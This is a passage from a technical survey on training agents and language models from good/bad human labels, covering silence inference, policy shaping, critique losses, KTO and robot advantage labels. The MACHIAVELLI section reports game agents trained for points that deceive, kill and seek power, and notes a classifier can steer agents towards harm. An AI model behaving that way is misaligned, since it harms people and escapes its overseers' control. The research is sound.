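where n₀(a) is the number of silences after the action and ω is the logarithm of the ratio of the two entries in the silence row. For the trainer in the example, κ is 1.39 and ω is −1.05, so a silence counts about three quarters as much as a "wrong". For a trainer who mostly criticizes, ω is positive.

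### Working out the trainer's habits

An agent that meets a new trainer doesn't know μ₊ and μ₋. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes how a version called I-SABL infers them. Suppose that, in situations where the labels have already made the right answer clear, the trainer praised 18 of 20 right actions and ignored 17 of 20 wrong ones. The agent can infer that this trainer mostly praises, so silence in other situations suggests a wrong action. I-SABL does this by expectation-maximization, the method that Dawid and Skene used for medical records. It starts with every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ equally probable, then alternates between estimating the right actions and reweighting the combinations. It replaces ω in the score with an average over the combinations, weighted by how well they fit the trainer's behaviour so far.

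The researchers tested both versions with people who trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog learned only from the trainer's feedback. Two comparison agents turned "good" into +1 and "bad" into −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, and the other counted it as 0.

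Counting silence as 0 leaves its meaning ambiguous. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that 0 is better than −1, so the agent might settle for an action that gets silence, but worse than +1, so it might look for a better one.

In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions, against 17% for the averaging agent that ignored silence and 19% for the other averaging agent. This version of SABL assumed that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so it learned nothing from silence, and its advantage must come from how it handled the explicit labels. One difference is that the averaging agents added up repeated key presses. A trainer who pressed "good" five times for one lucky guess could make that action look better than one that earned a single "good" every time. SABL used only the last press, which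 also let people correct a mistaken one.

The second study compared SABL and I-SABL, and 26 people finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL did worse than in the first study, probably because more of the trainers had experience with dogs and tended to give only praise. These figures leave out many people who gave up, including 55 of the 126 who started the first study.

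How much an agent can learn from silence depends on who trains it. In the two studies, for which the researchers recruited people from dog-training groups, trainers mostly praised in 125 of 227 sessions, used both praise and criticism in 93, mostly criticized in 6 and rarely gave any feedback in 3. Among paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, trainers used both praise and criticism in 446 of 519 sessions and mostly praised in 59. Showing a picture of a robot instead of a dog made no significant difference.

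Trainers whose silence meant approval were rare in both groups, which is another reason to doubt that silence meant approval in the Pac-Man study. But the Pac-Man volunteers watched a fairly competent player, whereas the dog trainers taught a beginner.

Loftin and colleagues always knew the right answer, so they could also measure C for the explicit labels. It was about 0.92 for the volunteers and 0.97 for one group of paid workers, well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But it is easy to see which way a dog should run to reach a rat, and people probably judge harder tasks less reliably. Some participants said their errors came from hitting the wrong button, which is the kind of mistake that Advise assumes.

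### When an agent misreads silence

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test how wrong assumptions about a trainer's silence affect learning. The agent had to identify which of 192 policies the trainer wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. When the trainer mostly praised, an agent that knew this found the policy after 65 steps on average. I-SABL, which infers the trainer's habit, took 69 steps, and an agent that ignored silence took 153. An agent that assumed the opposite habit, and so took silence as approval, failed in most runs. When the trainer mostly criticized, I-SABL needed 15 explicit labels, while the agent that ignored silence needed 37. Inferring the habit had no noticeable downside when the trainer used both kinds of label.

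These simulated trainers never changed strategy, but people do. In the first study, the trainers changed strategy in about 15% of sessions, most often from praise alone to praise and criticism. One participant praised every success at first, then only some of them as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. This participant's silence meant "wrong" early on, but by the end it often followed a success.

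An agent that keeps treating silence as a sign of error after the trainer's habit changes can unlearn a correct response. With the numbers from the example, three "right" labels give an action odds of 64 to 1 over an untried one, and four silences divide those odds by 66. A satisfied trainer who stops commenting would push the dog away from the action it had just learned. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's habit as more silences follow well-established actions, but it still assumes one habit for the whole session. Loftin and colleagues leave changing habits to future work. Advise ignores silence, so it learns more slowly but avoids this problem.

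### Judging the last move or naming the next one

Labels also affect the person who gives them. In the human part of *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening had 24 people who weren't machine learning experts train two agents by voice. The agents had to find an injured man in a small maze and take him to the exit without touching radiation. One agent used policy shaping. People praised or criticized it in their own words, and software classified each comment as positive or negative. The other agent took spoken directions ("up", "down", "left" or "right") and followed each one for several steps.

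People rated the agent that took directions better on all five scales. They found it less frustrating and more intelligent, its use of their input clearer and more immediate, and its performance closer to what they had intended. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

Part of the difference is that the trainer can see a direction working, because the agent turns right as soon as someone says "right". A "bad" only changes the probability of a move the agent has already made, so the trainer sees no effect until the agent returns to the same place. Even then, the agent picks its move at random from the combined policy, so it sometimes goes against the feedback. Krening found that agents that followed advice only some of the time frustrated people more, because they seemed to ignore it. According to *Effect of Interaction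 Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, people's satisfaction with teaching in this earlier research was closely tied to how quickly the agent responded and how faithfully it followed advice.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to policy shaping. The software that sorted people's comments was trained on film reviews, so it may have misclassified some of them, whereas four direction words leave less room for error. Policy shaping would have had cleaner labels if people had given feedback with two buttons.

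Krening also argues that people may want the agent to do the task their way, not just learn faster. In simulation, two instructions took the agent along the shortest route, which passed next to the radiation and earned 102 points. Four instructions took it along a safer route that earned 100. A trainer who prefers the safer route can use advice to keep the agent on it. But an agent that keeps learning from reward may eventually return to the shorter route, and the trainer may feel ignored.

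People also differ from an oracle in when they speak. In the same simulations, when the adviser spoke at random on a fifth of the steps, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps spent many games walking into walls. A person would have corrected it at once. People tend to speak when it matters, so their comments are more useful than the same number made at random moments. Advise models people's comments as if they came at random.

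### Labels that miss their move

Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem of late labels by making Pac-Man wait. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report that people usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so between 6 and 24 actions could pass before the trainer's response. They applied each response to the action six steps back and, with decreasing weight, to earlier actions. An Advise agent could similarly divide a label among several recent moves, since Δ doesn't have to be a whole number.

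A reviewer of the 2013 work suggested that much of people's inconsistency may be delay, and that Advise might handle it better than competing methods because it allows for inconsistent labels. This is plausible if the late labels land on moves at random. Suppose 30% of the labels from a trainer with C = 0.8 land on the next move, and half of those are correct for that move. The effective C would be 0.71, and the label weight would fall from 1.39 to 0.90. An agent with the right Ĉ would still learn, but more slowly.

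Regular delays do more harm. If Pac-Man enters a dead end and the trainer's "bad" always arrives one move late, it is attached to the turn back towards the exit, which is the best move there. Because the mistake is the same each time, more labels only strengthen it. The 2013 oracle responded immediately, so those experiments don't show how Advise handles either case.

Some labels are meant to encourage the agent or to comment on what the trainer expects it to do next, rather than to judge a past move. Cederborg and colleagues cite research by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people gave feedback for these reasons. When the researchers added a separate button for encouragement, people used the feedback channel this way less often, and the agent learned better. A clearer interface may therefore be an easier fix than a more complicated model of the trainer.

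### Approval in stages

People also praise moves they will later want the agent to drop. The reviewer who asked Griffith and colleagues about teaching a rat to pull a chain was worried about expert animal trainers, but ordinary people do this too. One participant in the dog study allowed mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had "learned" the right answer. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback on the same step depends on how well the agent has been doing, and their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.

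Advise makes no such comparison. Suppose a trainer approves of touching the chain 20 times and then wants the rat to pull it. If the trainer only stops praising touches, Δ stays at 20. If the trainer says "wrong" after every touch, it takes 20 corrections to cancel the early praise. At Ĉ = 0.8, the odds for touching are still 16 to 1 after 18 corrections, so the agent will rarely try pulling, and the trainer will have few chances to praise it.

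Griffith and colleagues relied on the policy learned from reward to correct the old labels. That isn't possible in a task like the dog and the rats, where the trainer is the only source of feedback.

The advice agent has a simpler rule. As Krening explains, it keeps only the latest instruction for each state, so people can correct a mistake or change their minds with one new instruction. But one mistaken instruction also replaces a good one. A compromise for Advise would be to shrink the old count by 10% each time a new label arrives. Twenty approvals would then give a Δ of about 8.8, which six disapprovals would cancel. But Δ could never rise above 10, and the agent would need a decay rate, a setting that Advise was meant to avoid.

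## How are critiques of single actions used to train neural networks?

Advise and the later version by Erskine and colleagues keep a separate count of labels for every action in every state. A count is useful only if the agent returns to the state, as it often does in the small Pac-Man game. A robot arm practically never returns to the same state, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Δ is therefore almost always zero for every action, and the feedback policy gives all actions the same probability, however many movements the trainer has already labeled.

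One workaround is to sort states into groups coarse enough to recur, as Erskine and colleagues did with glucose readings. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of quantities. With ten ranges for each, four quantities make 10,000 groups and eight make 100 million.

A neural network does not need similar states to be grouped. It computes its output from the state using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training it on one state also changes its output for similar states. A "bad" label in one state can therefore affect the agent in states it has never visited. Researchers have used this in three main ways. They train the policy directly on the critiques, train a separate network to predict the labels, or leave a trained agent unchanged and adjust its action probabilities while it acts.

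### Critiques as training examples

In 2010, Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, had people teach an agent to command five soldiers against five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. At each decision, a soldier could attack any of the ten units on the map, including its own side. The battles were too fast for live comments, so the person paused and scrolled back and forth through a battle, marking any possible action as good or bad, including actions the agent hadn't taken. For example, someone who disliked an attack could mark it as bad and a better target as good.

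Judah and colleagues assume that the person has in mind, for each state, a set of actions that are equally good. The agent should choose something from that set, and it doesn't matter what. People mark only a few actions, so the agent has to guess the rest of the set. An action marked good belongs to it with probability 1 − ε₊, an action marked bad with probability ε₋, and an unmarked action with probability δ. The expected probability that the policy picks an action from the set is then

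δ + (1 − ε₊ − δ) π(c⁺) + (ε₋ − δ) π(c⁻),

where π(c⁺) is the total probability that the policy gives to actions marked good, and π(c⁻) is the total for actions marked bad. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of this expression, added up over the critiqued states. In their experiments, Judah and colleagues set both error rates to 0 and δ to 0.5, which leaves, apart from a constant,

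−ln(1 + π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)).

The simplified formula in the original lacks the minus sign, presumably because of a misprint. Suppose Pac-Man's policy gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. If the person labels moving up as good, the loss starts at −0.22 and falls to −0.69 as the probability of moving up rises to 1. If the person labels moving down as bad, the loss starts at 0.29 and falls to 0 as the probability of moving down drops to 0.

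The policy in Wargus scored each action with a weighted sum of 27 hand-written features, such as the target's health, and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The loss needs only a policy whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, so it also works for neural networks.

To combine the critiques with experience, the agent maximizes

λU − (1 − λ)L,

where L is the critique loss and U estimates the reward the policy would earn, based on practice battles. With λ = 1 the agent learns only from reward, and with λ = 0 only from the critiques. Judah and colleagues found that no fixed schedule for λ suited every user. Their system therefore trains a policy for each of 11 values from 0 to 1, tries each policy in the game, and keeps the one that scores best. Advise sets the influence of the labels from the trainer's reliability, whereas this system sets it from the results.

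In a controlled test, Judah and colleagues used the critiques from the best and the worst trainer on each of two maps and gave the agent up to 100 practice battles. The score is the number of hit points the winning team has left, and it is negative if the agent loses.

| Map | Number of labels | Labels only | Labels and 100 practice battles | 100 practice battles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 | −79.2 |
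| 1 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 | −79.2 |
| 2 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 | −33.7 |
| 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 | −33.7 |

On the first map, one person's 33 labels were far more useful than another's 115, though practice made up for the weaker set. Learning from reward alone reached only −7.4 on the first map and 12.1 on the second, even after 500 battles.

In the user study, ten people each trained two systems on different maps. One system learned only from critiques, and the other also practised. People had 30 minutes to train the critique-only system and 60 for the combined system, to allow for the practice. Nine people got the critique-only system to win with at least 50 hit points to spare, and six did so with the combined system. For a margin of at least 80 hit points, the numbers were six with the critique-only system and four with the combined system, and for at least 100, two people succeeded with each.

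This reverses the controlled result, seemingly because of how people behaved. Practice took three to seven minutes at a time, and most people gave the critique-only system nearly twice as much advice. Some also became frustrated when the agent played badly after practice, as if it had ignored them. Judah and colleagues suggest that trainers check in from time to time instead of waiting. Ten people are too few to settle the comparison, but Krening later found the same frustration with agents that seemed to disregard advice.

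### Why "good" carries more information than "bad"

A "good" from a flawless trainer identifies the one best action, while a "bad" rules out only one, so the difference in information between them grows with the number of actions. With Pac-Man's four moves, it takes three "bad" labels to learn as much as from one "good", and with the ten targets in Wargus it takes nine. Measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, a "good" gives 2 bits and a "bad" 0.42 when there are four actions. With ten actions, a "good" gives 3.32 bits and a "bad" 0.15.

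One "good" still shifts the action probabilities more than one "bad" when some feedback is wrong. With ten equally likely actions and C = 0.8, the one-best formula raises an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.31 after one "good". After one "bad", it raises the probability of each of the other nine actions from 0.1 to only 0.108.

The parameter δ in the critique loss controls part of this difference. It is the share of actions that are good, so it should be near 0.1 if only one target in ten is worth attacking. If a policy initially chooses the action marked good with probability 0.1 and learns always to choose it, the expression inside the logarithm rises from 0.19 to 1 when δ is 0.1, more than fivefold. At the δ of 0.5 that Judah and colleagues used, it rises from 0.55 to 1, less than double. A "bad" label can contribute a factor of at most 1.11 in both cases. Their setting therefore undervalues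 praise in a game with few good moves, as a prior of one half does in the per-action version of Advise.

"Bad" is easier to give than "good", because the trainer only has to see one better move instead of comparing them all. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about classification, where people can name a category that an item doesn't belong to without searching a long list for the right one. The paper shows that a program can learn to classify from such labels alone, without bias, if its loss meets a symmetry condition. The program needs more of these labels than ordinary ones because each is less informative, and it can learn from both kinds at the same time.

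Feedback that gives little information about the best action can also be valuable. A "bad" that stops Pac-Man from stepping into the ghost leaves three moves open, but it saves 500 points.

### A network that predicts the labels

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz present Deep Policy Shaping, which uses the labels to train a second network rather than the policy. For every action in a given state, this network estimates the probability y that the action is optimal. Several actions can be optimal at once, as in the per-action formula.

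The network sees only labels from a trainer with consistency C, so whether an action really is optimal is a hidden variable. The probability of a "good" is

yC + (1 − y)(1 − C),

and the probability of a "bad" is y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C. The loss is minus the logarithm of whichever applies. At C = 1 this is the ordinary loss for yes-or-no predictions. At C = 0.5 both expressions equal one half whatever y is, so training ignores the labels.

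At values of C in between, a label has little effect if it contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the network estimates from similar positions that moving up has a 99% probability of being optimal, and the trainer says "bad". The ordinary loss would push down the network's score for moving up (the number it converts into y) with a strength of 0.99. At C = 0.8, this loss pushes with a strength of 0.029, about 1/34 as strong.

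Wei and colleagues say that their loss matches the original method when states repeat. This is true of the probability of a single label, but a network trained on many labels for the same move ends up somewhere else. The loss treats the hidden truth as if it could differ from one label to the next, so y settles at the value that best explains the share of "good" labels:

y = (share − (1 − C)) / (2C − 1).

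If 60 of 100 labels are "good" and C is 0.8, y is 0.67. It stays there after a thousand labels with the same split, whereas the odds in Advise keep growing. The loss thus gives some protection, perhaps unintended, against mistakes that many trainers share. The drawback is that ten honest labels add no more confidence than one, and a single "good" pulls y to 1 unless something else in the training prevents this.

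The agent multiplies the label network's output by the action probabilities of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values, and then rescales the result. A DQN is an off-policy learner, which means it can learn from actions that another policy chose. The labels can therefore influence the agent's choice of actions without changing the Q-values directly. Because the label network may fit errors in the labels, Wei and colleagues also force its outputs towards 0.5 over time. At the settings they tried, the largest possible deviation from 0.5 halves every 23,000 to 231,000 steps.

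Wei and colleagues tested the method on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent can turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and it earns a point for each step the arm's tip is close to a target. A DQN trained beforehand served as the trainer and labeled an action good if the action's Q-value was within 2.5% of the best. The trainer gave about 1,000 labels, all in the first 10,000 steps, and some were flipped at random. The method was compared with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, which predicts the trainer's feedback as a number and weighs that prediction against the Q-values. The table gives the area under the learning curve, in millions, averaged over 100 random settings of each method's parameters.

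| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | Plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.76 | 14.20 | 13.55 |
| 75% | 14.14 | 13.63 | 13.55 |
| 60% | 13.33 | 12.71 | 13.55 |

Only the gain from perfect labels was clearly significant. With labels that were 60% accurate, Deep Policy Shaping was no better than learning without a trainer, and DQN-TAMER was significantly worse. By the arithmetic for Advise, a label that is 60% accurate is worth about a seventh of one that is 75% accurate, so a thousand of them should not help much. When Wei and colleagues picked the best of ten settings for each method, Deep Policy Shaping beat the plain DQN by 35%, 15% and 6%, though the last gain was not significant. DQN-TAMER then did slightly better at 60%. As Wei and colleagues argue, averaging over random settings is the more relevant comparison, because a person who trains a robot can't repeat the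 training a hundred times to tune it.

The experiment leaves out the hardest part of learning from people, which is that nobody knows how often their labels are correct. Wei and colleagues always set C to the true share of correct labels, and in the shorter *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021) they say they plan to test wrong values. The errors were also random and equally common in every state. Wei and colleagues add that neural networks need a lot of data, and suggest applying each label to several neighbouring states or letting the agent choose what to ask.

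### Changing a finished policy

Labels can also come from a classifier that can already partly distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried this on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. They spent six months annotating the games' source code to measure how often an agent stole, injured or killed. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

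Hendrycks and colleagues trained an agent that learned Q-values for typed game commands. A language model trained on everyday moral judgments scored each command, and if the score passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 points from that command's Q-value when choosing, which effectively banned it. The immorality score fell from 3.13 to 1.90 per game, and the share of the game completed hardly changed (3.68% against 3.64%). The paper's text reports a 64% reduction in immorality, but the scores in its table give 39%. The agents also completed so little of the games that the result is weak evidence about skilled play.

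When Hendrycks and colleagues had the agent subtract points in proportion to the classifier's score, with no threshold, immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, because small errors in the score disturbed every choice. When the labels came from the annotations themselves, and so were always right, the ban cut immorality to 0.13, while a penalty of 0.5 in the reward cut it only to 1.26. The two penalties differ in size, which may explain part of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a reward penalty can take an action's consequences into account, which a judgment of the command alone can't.

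In 2023, Pan and colleagues built a larger benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, with 134 text games and annotations for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. Their "artificial conscience" also lowered the Q-values of harmful actions during training, so changing the agent's values requires retraining it.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, avoid this by leaving the trained agent untouched. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on other games, and at test time they mixed its preferences with the agent's own policy:

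π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a).

At α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and at α = 1 the classifier decides alone. The tests covered ten games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and harms relative to those of an agent that plays at random.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
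| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points and power-seeking by 67, but the game score nearly halved, and the agent was close to random play on all three measures. Applying the conscience during training led to about as many violations as α = 0.2 but a higher game score, 27.7 compared with 19.2. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms training-time shaping in ethical behaviour, which is true at the higher settings of α, but the agent then loses much of its game score.

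The method does better on the harm it targets than on the violation totals, which average over agents that each avoided one kind of harm. The killing score fell from 162 to 101 at α = 0.5 and to 50 at α = 1, and the deception score fell from 142 to 79 and 65 at the same settings.

Part of the lost score probably comes from the mixing rule. Mujtaba and colleagues cite the 2013 work for it, but Advise multiplies the two policies, while this method averages them, much as Control Sharing does. Suppose the agent gives killing a probability of 0.9 and sparing 0.1, while the classifier gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging at α = 0.5 leaves killing at 0.455, while multiplying and renormalizing cuts it to 0.083. In a harmless choice, where the classifier gives both actions 0.5, averaging turns the agent's 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0.3, which makes it play worse with no benefit, while multiplying leaves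 the probabilities unchanged. Nobody seems to have compared the two rules on the benchmark.

Labeling an action "bad" doesn't identify a good one, and this also affects these agents because their classifier can rule out a harm without identifying the decent option. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative.

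Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method in reverse, steering agents trained with a conscience towards harm. At α = 0.8 the killing score was 163, the same as for an agent trained without one. The researchers present this as a way to undo mistaken training, but it also means that whoever controls the classifier controls the agent's behaviour.

### Robots that receive the label as an input

Robotics has lately produced a way of using good and bad labels that combines training with steering at run time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a report from the company Physical Intelligence, train a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The training goes as follows:

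1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. An operator can take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. If an action improves this prediction by more than a threshold, the system labels it with the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise with "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
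4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. At run time, the robot gets the positive label as a request.

Bad attempts are useful here, because the network learns from them what to do when the label is negative, and so what to avoid when it is positive. The label means "better than usual" instead of "best", so it is a weaker claim than in Advise. The combination rule is nevertheless close to the one in Advise. Amin and colleagues derive the improved policy as

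π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × (π_ref(a | positive) / π_ref(a))^β,

where π_ref is the behaviour in the data. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that action a gets a positive label. The formula thus multiplies a policy by the evidence from labels, and β sets the weight of that evidence. At β = 1, the robot only has to act on the positive label.

Amin and colleagues report that the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. It also clearly outperformed a more conventional reinforcement learning method trained on the same robot data. The company ran these tests on its own system.

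Several groups extended the idea in 2026. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, and *STEAM* (2026) both turn a learned estimate of progress into binary labels. In ROVE, the network predicts a movement under each label and the robot follows

v_neg + β(v_pos − v_neg).

If the positive prediction is 10 millimetres to the left and the negative one is 6, β = 1.5 gives a movement of 12 millimetres, which takes the robot further from the bad prediction than the good one alone would. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) takes its labels more directly from people. When an operator takes over, the operator's movements are labelled 1 and the robot movements they replace are labelled 0. Each intervention therefore labels both a bad action and the good one to take instead, a pair that Judah and colleagues' users could give by marking two actions.

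A network can learn to ignore the label on an action. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested policies that receive a numerical score for the action as an input, and found that across 20 simulated tasks they often acted much the same whatever the score. Training with random scores also changed the parameters in nearly the same direction as training with true ones.

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) compared one quality label for a whole attempt with a separate label for each step. Whole-attempt labels led to 84.3% success on one simulated task, compared with 48.0% for step labels, and to 13.3% compared with 3.7% on a harder one. The score for a step depended as much on the stage of the task as on how well the robot was doing, so the robot could improve that score without getting closer to finishing. A program computed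 the step labels from a short window of movement. A person who judges a step by where it leads might do better, but the result undermines the idea that finer labels are always more useful.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods spread a label to similar states. Random errors in those states tend to cancel, so a network can learn the right action even when each state has too few labels for counting to work. Consistent errors spread to new states. If a trainer always misjudges dead ends, a network will be wrong even in dead ends it hasn't visited, whereas a counting agent will be wrong only in those it has.

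Training directly on critiques, with the error rates set to zero as Judah and colleagues did, makes wrong criticism much more harmful than wrong praise. If a policy correctly goes up 99% of the time and the trainer marks up as bad, the loss is 4.6, and it grows as the policy becomes surer. If the trainer instead marks down as good by mistake, the loss for a policy that ignores the label is at most 0.69. Setting ε₋ to 0.2 would reduce the loss from ignoring the wrong "bad" to about 0.9. In their system, λ protected the agent by letting it try a policy that gave the critiques less weight. When the agent went from using half of one user's labels to three quarters, its score fell from −86 to −130, and about 20 practice battles reversed the damage. But λ applies to all the critiques together, so the agent can't keep a trainer's accurate labels and drop the wrong ones.

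Deep Policy Shaping discounts every label according to C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. As the labels' influence fades, the game's reward can correct the errors that remain. The discount protects less well against wrong labels when the assumed C is inaccurate.

When a classifier steers a finished policy, nothing corrects the classifier's mistakes. The classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI study were right 88.8% of the time on average and caught 89.6% of harmful actions, but harmful actions are rare, so most alarms were false. For killing, the published figures imply that only about one in nine flagged actions was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues regard false alarms as the smaller risk, since they make the agent more cautious. In these games, though, they are probably another reason the agent lost points. An agent that learns with the ban in place can find a route around false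 alarms, unlike one that has stopped learning, which may explain why the agent with the training-time conscience kept so much more of its score.

The robot method has a similar weakness because it always labels human corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy correction then becomes an example of what to do, and removing it means retraining the policy. A bad classifier attached to a finished policy is easier to deal with, since developers can replace it without changing the agent.

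## How are thumbs-up and thumbs-down used to train language models?

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a click on either one is a critique of a single action. The state is the prompt, including the conversation so far, and the action is the whole reply. The chatbot's policy gives every possible reply a probability. The reference model (the language model before training on feedback) corresponds to the learned policy π_R, since it supplies the probabilities that the labels then change. But those probabilities come from text rather than from rewards in a game, so they reflect how likely a reply is more than how good it is.

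Counting labels works no better for chatbots than for robots, because a chatbot almost never writes the same hundred-word reply twice. The network has to generalize from one reply to similar ones.

### What a thumbs-up means

In Advise, "right" means no better action was available, but a person who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen one reply and found it good enough. Many other replies might have pleased them just as much, including the same answer in different words. Under the one-best formula, a thumbs-up for one reply would count against all of those. The per-action formula fits better because it allows many replies to be good. A thumbs-down means "not good enough" and rules out only one of an enormous number of possible replies.

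A thumbs-up also doesn't distinguish a perfect reply from an acceptable one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), about a small language model that learns from its users, tries to recover this difference from what people write back. A model first decides whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which rules out sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. If so, the model scores the reply 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 if one part missed what the user asked for, and 0 for wrong.

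### One reply, one label

Until 2024, the best-known methods for training language models on human feedback needed a person to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) then raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs only one reply and one label. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size.

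KTO works as follows:

1. For each rated reply y, compute the log ratio r = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. It is zero if training hasn't changed the reply's probability and positive if the reply has become more likely.
2. Compute the reference point z₀, which is the average log ratio over the replies that the new model itself would write. It measures how far the model has moved overall.
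3. Give the reply a value between 0 and its weight. The value is λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked the reply and λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for liked and disliked replies.
4. Change the model's parameters to raise the average value. The loss for each reply is its weight minus its value.

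Suppose a reply has a log ratio of 0.5, so it is now 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model. With a reference point z₀ of 0.1, and β and both weights set to 1, r − z₀ is 0.4. If the user liked the reply, its value is σ(0.4) = 0.60, and training raises its probability further. If the user disliked it, its value is σ(−0.4) = 0.40, and training lowers its probability.

The reference point z₀ keeps the model from increasing the value of a liked reply by raising its log ratios everywhere, because z₀ rises with them and cancels the gain. Computing z₀ exactly is slow because it requires generating many replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a training batch with the reply to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative. Leaving z₀ out lowered the score on a test of maths word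 problems by 4.0 points and on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 3.6.

### When one kind of thumb is rarer

Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights for liked replies (λ_U) and disliked replies (λ_D) so that the liked replies count between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as the disliked ones. If users gave 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, and λ_D were 1, λ_U would be between 1/9 and 1/6.

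These weights also set how much approval a reply needs before KTO makes it more likely. If users disagree about a reply, the loss raises its probability only when the share of thumbs-up times λ_D exceeds the share of thumbs-down times λ_U. With λ_U = 9, the reply needs more than 90% approval, and with λ_U = 6 it needs about 86%. KTO would make a reply with 80% approval less likely, because it did worse than the average reply in that data. This seems reasonable if the users are lenient, but leaving both weights at 1 would make the same reply more likely.

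The recommended range also shows that KTO draws less on psychology than its name suggests. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO worked best when gains counted at least as much as losses, perhaps because good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad answers lower them. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting losses more heavily for tasks such as avoiding toxic replies. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge bets.

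### Mislabeled replies

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO works well despite wrong labels because replies that are very hard to fit have little effect on training. Training pushes a reply's probability up or down with a strength proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ stands for σ(β(r − z₀)). This factor is 0.24 in the example above. If the model has learned from many other replies that a certain kind of answer is bad, r − z₀ for one such answer might be −5. If a user then gives that answer a thumbs-up by mistake, the factor is 0.0066, about one thirty-sixth as large.

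However, KTO can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard for the model to learn. It may therefore miss the uncommon cases that matter most, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce that risk. At their recommended default β of 0.1, r − z₀ has to reach −50 before the push shrinks by the same factor. A reply of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches −50 if each token becomes only about 10% less likely, so the protection against wrong labels is probably stronger for long replies than for short ones.

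Deep Policy Shaping bases a similar discount on the trainer's consistency C. KTO does not estimate how reliable its users are, so developers have to choose β by trying different values.

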